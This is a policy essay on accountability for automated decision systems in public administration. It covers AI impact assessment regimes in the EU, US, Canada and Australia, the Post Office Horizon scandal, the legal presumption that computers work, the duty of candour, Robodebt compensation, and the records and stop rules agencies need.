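| EU: Article 27 of the AI Act | Binding regulation, from December 2027 for public bodies' listed high-risk uses | Who may be harmed and how, human oversight, and what happens if harm occurs |
| United States: memorandum M-25-21 | Policy binding on federal agencies | Testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses |
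| Australia: federal AI policy | Government policy | An assessment of risks against national AI ethics principles |
| United Kingdom: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Policy for central government | A public record of how a tool works, how officials use it and what its risks are |
| Council of Europe: HUDERIA | Voluntary method | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with the views of affected people |

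In the Dutch human rights assessment, which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021, lawyers, data specialists and managers discuss why they want the algorithm, what data it uses and how staff will act on its output. They then identify the fundamental rights at stake and ask whether a less intrusive method would work. This would have been a good way to question the childcare benefit model's use of nationality. But the discussion can reach the wrong conclusion, and it produces no score to compare with another agency's.

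HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted in 2024, puts more weight on the people affected. An agency using it considers how serious a possible harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether it could be reversed and how likely it is. The agency also consults affected groups, plans how to reduce the harm and repeats the process as circumstances change. Considering severity separately from likelihood is useful for benefit decisions because an error may be rare but leave somebody unable to pay rent.

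Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. These include systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. The body must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee it, and the arrangements for complaints. It must then notify a national regulator of the results. In similar cases, the body can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the supplier, but must update information that is out of date.

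The Article 27 duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, with the other main rules for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, explains. The European Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 (Matheson, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, 2026), and the Council has given its final approval (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*). A European agency therefore cannot yet be in breach of Article 27, though it may already need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR.

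The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law also extends the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, when this is strictly necessary and the agency applies safeguards. It gives the example of scoring tools for public permits and licences, where bias could keep some groups from getting public services. Agencies will therefore have clearer permission to test for bias well before they have to complete the assessment.

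M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, comes closest to requiring evidence of a model's behaviour. Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, in conditions like those it will face, and complete an impact assessment that covers data quality, the model's capability and the results of an independent review. An official must also accept the remaining risk. These requirements apply only if the agency classifies the use as high-impact.

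Australia's federal policy also relies on an initial classification. Officials make a short assessment of a proposed use, then a fuller one if they find more than a low risk. The UK standard is mainly for disclosure. It asks departments to list the impact assessments they have carried out, but an entry in the public register does not certify that those assessments were sound.

### Whether agencies comply

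The best evidence on compliance comes from the United States, because the government publishes a list of federal AI uses every year. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) matched entries for the same systems across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 lists.

In 2024, agencies had to identify uses of AI that affected people's rights or safety. M-25-21 merged these two categories into "high-impact", which it defined by the same kinds of effects. Of 272 uses that agencies classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were not classified as high-impact in 2025. Agencies did not have to report an impact assessment, monitoring or an appeal process for those 44. In most cases they gave no reason for the change or used a template sentence.

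Some of the 44 may have been wrongly classified in 2024. But an agency that removes a system from the category escapes most of the reporting that would let outsiders judge whether the removal was justified. Canada has a similar problem at the boundary of Level I.

Trends in disclosure across the US lists can also be misleading. Das and colleagues compared agencies' answers to four mandatory questions about the same uses in 2024 and 2025. One agency supplied 89 per cent of the answers that were new in 2025, and another accounted for 84 per cent of those that had disappeared. A claim that "federal agencies now report more about their AI" could therefore be true largely because one agency answered more questions. Fewer than one in five high-impact uses had an established training programme for the people operating them.

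Earlier checks found more basic gaps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 lists it reviewed. Matching entries across years was also difficult, because the 2024 list had no identification numbers and agencies often renamed their systems. A claimant might therefore be unable to find what an agency had said about a system two years earlier.

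Canada published its first government-wide AI Register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86 per cent were for internal use. It also found that the entries contained much more about technical capabilities than about staff training, uncertainty or how officials use their judgment. The paper warns that such registers could turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise".

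Dividing the number of published AIAs by 409 gives a poor measure of compliance, because many registered systems do not contribute to administrative decisions and need no AIA. A tool for internal use may well need one, however, since an officer who reads a risk score is an internal user. The government could make compliance measurable by stating in each register entry whether the system needs an AIA and, if it does, linking to the AIA.

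The AIAs published on the Open Government Portal do cover some important systems, including tools that help process disability benefits for veterans and applications from privately sponsored refugees. The entry for a border reporting programme was released in November 2024 and modified in February 2026, so departments do return to some records, but the date alone does not show whether they reassessed the system.

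Published records can also go out of date, as Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check did. Research cited in the study of the US lists found that developers filling in similar documents for AI models were least likely to complete the sections on limitations and evaluation, which a court would need most.

### What an official can tell a court

A completed assessment is good evidence of what a public body considered and when. Courts distrust reasons given after the fact, but an assessment published before launch cannot have been written for the lawsuit. If it records that officials asked about errors affecting disabled applicants, looked at test results and changed the system, it may help them show that they made adequate inquiries and, in England, that they had due regard under the equality duty.

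Proof that a public authority completed an impact assessment does not stop a court from finding the assessment inadequate. South Wales Police had completed a data protection impact assessment for their facial recognition cameras. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that the assessment did not comply with the Data Protection Act 2018 because it had not properly dealt with the risks to people's rights, including those from the wide discretion the rules left to officers.

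An assessment can also create obligations. In *Agraira* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that published guidelines had created a legitimate expectation that officials would follow the immigration procedure they described, because the guidelines were clear and unqualified. Suppose a department writes in its AIA that an officer reads every file before refusing it, but later lets the software refuse some applications. An applicant could argue that the department had promised a procedure and not followed it. It is uncertain whether a court would treat answers in an AIA as such a promise, but departments should write them assuming it might.

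The consequences are less clear if a Canadian department never completes an AIA. The directive is an internal instrument and lacks the binding force of a statute. Under the 2023 version, the Treasury Board could respond to non-compliance by taking measures against departments or individuals. A claimant could still cite the missing assessment as evidence that the department did not know how its system worked, but would probably need to connect this with a legal fault in the decision made about them. Article 27 of the AI Act will put European claimants in a stronger position on this point, because the duty is part of a binding regulation.

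Critics can fairly call Canada's regime self-certification, because the official responsible for a programme must also complete its AIA and may want the project to launch. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission by a campaign group, called for mandatory safety cases and continuous monitoring, comparable to the safeguards in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case would at least require the department to support each claim with evidence. That would be excessive for a tool that sorts correspondence, but not for one that decides disability benefits.

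The 2024 draft amendments responded to part of this criticism. They required a senior official to approve a summary of how the system was fair, effective and compliant, and to send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would also monitor how departments carried out the policy. This gives somebody outside the programme a chance to object, although anyone reading the summary would still depend on what the department chose to include.

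The argument for keeping the form is that it makes false or careless answers easier to find. University of Toronto researchers could compare IRCC's account of its triage system with applicants' experiences because the department had published an assessment. The AIA also includes a question about whether a project needs new legal authority, and why. If Robodebt's officials had faced that question in a public form, they could have given the same wrong answer they gave Cabinet. But the answer would have had a date and a responsible official, and lawyers outside government could have challenged it in 2015 instead of waiting for individual debts to reach a tribunal.

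That benefit depends on the AIA being published and its answers being specific enough to disprove. "We have measures to reduce bias" is hard to disprove, but "In March, we compared error rates for 1,500 disabled and 1,500 other applicants, and the results are attached" can be checked. If that statement is true, an official can repeat it in court, but should also produce the test itself, because the AIA proves only that the department reported having done it.

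## Who answers when an assurance proves wrong?

A public body may learn after publishing a test result that the test was faulty, or that the system has changed since. It then has to explain what happened, let somebody else judge its conduct, and put right the harm. Several institutions with different powers can hold it accountable for doing so.

| Institution | Example of its powers | Main limit |
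|---|---|---|
| Courts | In England and Wales, quash a decision or declare it unlawful | Unlawfulness alone does not entitle anyone to damages |
| Ombudsmen | In Australia, demand documents and recommend compensation | Cannot order an agency to pay |
| Auditors | In the United States, examine a whole programme and report to Congress | Do not decide individual complaints |
| Data protection authorities | In the Netherlands, inspect a system and impose a fine, as in the childcare benefits scandal | Concerned with personal data, not with who is owed a benefit |
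| Parliaments | In the United Kingdom, question ministers and change the law | Often act slowly, and only with enough political support |

All of them depend heavily on what the public body tells them. Officials deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman about Robodebt, and the Royal Commission later recommended a legal duty for agency heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman's investigations, according to Hamilton (2023) on the Australian Parliament's website.

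### What the Post Office said about Horizon

The clearest example of a false claim about reliability comes from the Post Office, a company owned by the British government. From 1999 it equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches and had to cover any losses they were responsible for. If Horizon showed that a branch should have held £5,000 more than it did, the Post Office could demand the money and bring its own criminal prosecution. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette.

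The Post Office maintained for years that Horizon was robust. It also said that nobody could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. In 2007 it won a High Court case against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire who blamed the computer for his shortfalls and had no lawyer at the trial. The judge found that Horizon had worked properly. Castleton had to pay about £26,000, plus some £321,000 in costs.

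In December 2019, after 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, Mr Justice Fraser found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. Fujitsu staff could also insert or alter transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had called every version of the software robust or something similar, but Fraser judged each version separately. The original, which branches used until about 2010, was "not remotely robust", and the robustness of its successor was questionable. Only the version introduced in 2017 was relatively robust.

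The Post Office's expert witness, Robert Worden, argued from averages. He calculated from the huge number of accounts Horizon had processed that a bug was very unlikely to explain any particular claimant's loss. Fraser rejected the calculation because of its assumptions. Such an argument is weak even if the average is right, as made-up figures show. Suppose 11,000 branches each produce one account a month, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. Horizon is then 99.99 per cent reliable but produces about 13 false shortfalls a year, or almost 200 in 15 years. If genuine shortfalls are equally rare, half the shortfalls investigators see are false.

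The Post Office had good reason to doubt its claims long before 2019. In July 2013 its barrister, Simon Clarke, advised that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had failed to mention bugs he knew about. Convicted subpostmasters did not receive this advice until late 2020. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for them, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had spent over £100 million of public money defending its position and was now opposing the first appeal about Capture, Horizon's predecessor (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

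Other public bodies had also relied on the Post Office. According to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, and in July 2026 critics were still accusing the department of delaying its review of those cases. Some of the lawyers involved may never have to answer for their part. The legal journalist Rose (2026) reports in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* that the board advising on compensation is worried about how far the profession's regulators can investigate them.

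### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the evidence. The Law Commission consulted on removing this rule in 1995. The Post Office supported the change, calling the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. After Parliament repealed section 69, courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence otherwise.

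A subpostmaster could in theory produce such evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs. Reforming the presumption would have given prosecutors a reason to look at the logs before going to court, though it would not have made the Post Office disclose what it knew.

The presumption applies in criminal cases. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) states that English law never introduced an equivalent for civil cases, which include judicial review. A benefits agency therefore cannot assume a judge will presume its model works. But Castleton's case was also civil, so a claimant without access to the system can lose even without a formal presumption.

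The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in January 2025 (*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, proposed that the level of scrutiny should depend on the kind of software, with the strictest for AI systems that output probabilities. It also proposed that the prosecution should bear the burden of showing reliability.

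In February 2026 Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, accepted in the Lords that the presumption can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". She opposed an amendment to abolish it because the change would also have covered text messages, vehicle licensing records and notes from doctors' surgeries, and might have brought the criminal courts to a standstill. According to Parallel Parliament, she saw a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence. The distinction is sensible, since hardly anyone disputes that a phone displays its messages correctly, while Horizon's calculated shortfall was often the only evidence that money was missing.

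Supporters withdrew the amendment in March, expecting the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, pointed out that this would leave the presumption in place. He also cited a letter in which the minister told him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, do not change the parts on expert and hearsay evidence, where a new rule might be expected.

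The United States has also hesitated over a proposed federal rule that would hold machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert witnesses. In May 2026 the responsible committee recommended no action for now (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

### The duty of candour

In judicial review in England and Wales, claimants do not automatically receive the other side's documents, and witnesses seldom face questioning in court. The courts rely instead on the duty of candour, which requires a public body to give a full and accurate explanation of all the facts relevant to the issues. In *Huddleston* (1986), the Court of Appeal compared this to playing with all the cards face up, since the public body starts with most of them. The duty applies from the first exchange of letters until the case ends.

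A public body must volunteer facts that harm its case. It cannot send the claimant 10,000 pages and leave them to find the important one. It must also not mislead the court, even by accident. In *Citizens UK* (2018), which concerned children in the Calais migrant camp, the Court of Appeal found a serious breach of these duties because the Home Office's evidence had left out part of the explanation for its very brief refusals, though the court did not find that anyone had intended to mislead.

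In 2020 Home Office officers seized the mobile phones of people arriving in small boats. When some of those people sued, the department denied having a blanket seizure policy. It later accepted that it had one, that the policy was unlawful and that it had failed in its duty of candour.

Suppose a department tells the court that its summarising tool omits an important fact in 1 per cent of files, then discovers that the people marking the test missed half of the omissions. If the error rate is relevant to the case, the department must promptly tell the court and the claimant that the true figure is about 2 per cent. It should also explain how the mistake happened and when staff first suspected it. It could not simply reword the claim as "the markers found omissions in 1 per cent of files", because that would still mislead a judge.

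The position is less clear once a case has finished. After a conviction, English prosecutors must disclose new material that might cast doubt on it, a duty the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Nunn* (2014). No general equivalent applies to administrative decisions. A department that used the wrong figure in ten earlier cases should still write to the claimants. People normally have at most three months to seek judicial review, so they need to know about the mistake to ask for more time.

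Other countries have different rules. Directions require Australian federal agencies to behave as "model litigants", which includes acting honestly and fairly. In Canada, the judge in the Chinook case of *Mehrara* did not require the officer's working notes.

### Australia's unfinished reforms

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions (recommendation 17.1). Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated systems, including for fairness and bias (recommendation 17.2).

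If Australia's employment department had published the business rules for the Targeted Compliance Framework, outside experts might have noticed that the rules no longer matched the law.

The government accepted both recommendations but has not carried them out. The wording made this easier, because a government asked to "consider" a law can accept the request without passing one. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to require transparency about where agencies use automation, human oversight of high-risk decisions with a power to override the system, and a right to fast review (Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026)). She opened debate on the bill with her second reading speech, but it cannot pass the lower house without support from the governing Labor Party, which has a majority there. According to The Medical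 Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the government had still not committed to such safeguards.

Chaney's main example was a tool that decides how much home support older people receive. She told parliament that for most of a year, officials could not override its result even when they believed it was wrong. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government let officials override results, but only those that are "clearly incorrect". An official who thinks a result is probably wrong may still be unable to change it.

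Australians may not know which agencies to ask about automation. The Information Commissioner's office checked agencies' websites and found that only 17 per cent disclosed their use of automated decision-making, according to Cyber Daily's *Information commissioner urges improvement of transparency regarding automated decision making in government* (2026). All the agencies were permitted to use it, but some may not have, so the figure does not prove that the other 83 per cent were hiding their use of it. Still, a member of the public usually could not tell an agency that used no automation from one that had failed to mention it.

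### Compensating 964 people

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examines how the employment department tried to compensate the 964 job seekers affected by the unlawful cancellations. It concludes that the approach was neither fair nor reasonable.

The department stopped the cancellations in July 2024 but did not announce this until February 2025, and it first wrote to the people affected in June 2025. In the meantime, Services Australia was still sending warnings. A letter dated 7 February 2025 told a job seeker that their payment might be cancelled the next time they missed a requirement.

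The department decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances properly. This is defensible in principle, because compensation is meant to cover loss. But the department had to guess what an official would have decided up to three years earlier, using records that the Ombudsman found were often minimal and generic. People had good reason to add to those records, because newly disclosed information led to 61 per cent of the decisions between July and September 2024 that a job seeker could not meet their requirements.

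The first letter did not give the date or reasons for the cancellation, so recipients could not easily tell which events they needed to prove. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim. The letter telling people they would receive compensation did not say how much.

By 1 December 2025, the department had recommended compensation for 651 people, averaging about A$1,440 each. Of the other 313 people, 54 had sent more information for a second review. The remaining 259 may have had nothing to add, but some may not have understood what the department wanted. About a quarter of all those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with 16 per cent of people using the employment service.

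The Ombudsman recommended that the department explain the original decision in simple language and help people describe all their losses before it decided on compensation. That would take more staff time, but the people who now have to find old documents did not cause the error.

At least the department could identify whose payments had stopped, because each cancellation under the relevant section left a record. Suppose instead that a language model had overlooked medical certificates in about 1,000 of 50,000 files. If the agency had not kept the model's inputs and outputs, it would have to reopen every file to find the people affected.

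### Records that allow a later check

An agency needs to keep enough information to reconstruct what happened in each case and to compare it with what it told the public.

| Record | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the agency had tested the version it used |
| Full prompt, including standing instructions | Whether the instructions matched the law |
| Input, as the model received it | Whether a document was missing or the model overlooked it |
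| Original output | What the model wrote before anyone edited it |
| The official's changes, with name and time | What the official corrected, and when |
| Final decision and letter | What the person affected was told |
| Test cases, answers and marking | Whether the published error rate was right |
| Each assurance, with its date and audience | Who needs a correction if it proves wrong |

These records would have helped settle where the invented job duties in the Canadian health scientist's refusal letter came from. The agency has to save the output itself, because staff may not be able to reproduce it later. The records must also show any later changes and who made them. Horizon's branch accounts were poor evidence partly because Fujitsu staff could change them without the subpostmaster knowing.

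Detailed records create a privacy risk, since prompts may contain medical histories. An agency can reduce this risk by limiting access and setting a deletion date, but the date should not be too early. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require public bodies using the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum would have been far too short for the Australian job seekers, who first heard from the department up to three years after losing their payments. It is safer to keep records for as long as someone can challenge the decision or the agency can claim money back because of it.

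The agency should also decide before launch what would make it stop using the system. Otherwise, managers will set the limit when they already have a backlog and a reason to tolerate more errors. Suppose an agency has promised that serious errors affect no more than 2 per cent of its summaries. Each month, experienced officers check 400 random cases. At a 2 per cent rate, they would expect to find serious errors in 8 of them. The agency could agree to stop if they find 15 or more.

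| True error rate | Chance of 15 or more errors in 400 cases |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% |
| 5% | About 90% |

If the true rate stays at 2 per cent, the agency has roughly a 17 per cent chance of at least one needless stop in a year. It could avoid most of these by raising the limit to 20 errors, but would then miss a rise to 5 per cent about half the time. An agency whose system can cut off somebody's income should prefer the lower limit.

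Some events should stop the system whatever the error rate, such as an unannounced change of model, a gap in the logs or an amendment to the governing Act. Use would resume once somebody had checked the new version, or checked the system against the new law. Australia's employment department (DEWR) set a similar condition after the cancellations. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), it promised that cancellations would not resume until it could clearly demonstrate that the process complied with the law.

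A named official needs the power to stop the system, and staff need to practise stopping it. In Australia, 45 people lost their payments after the department had ordered a pause.
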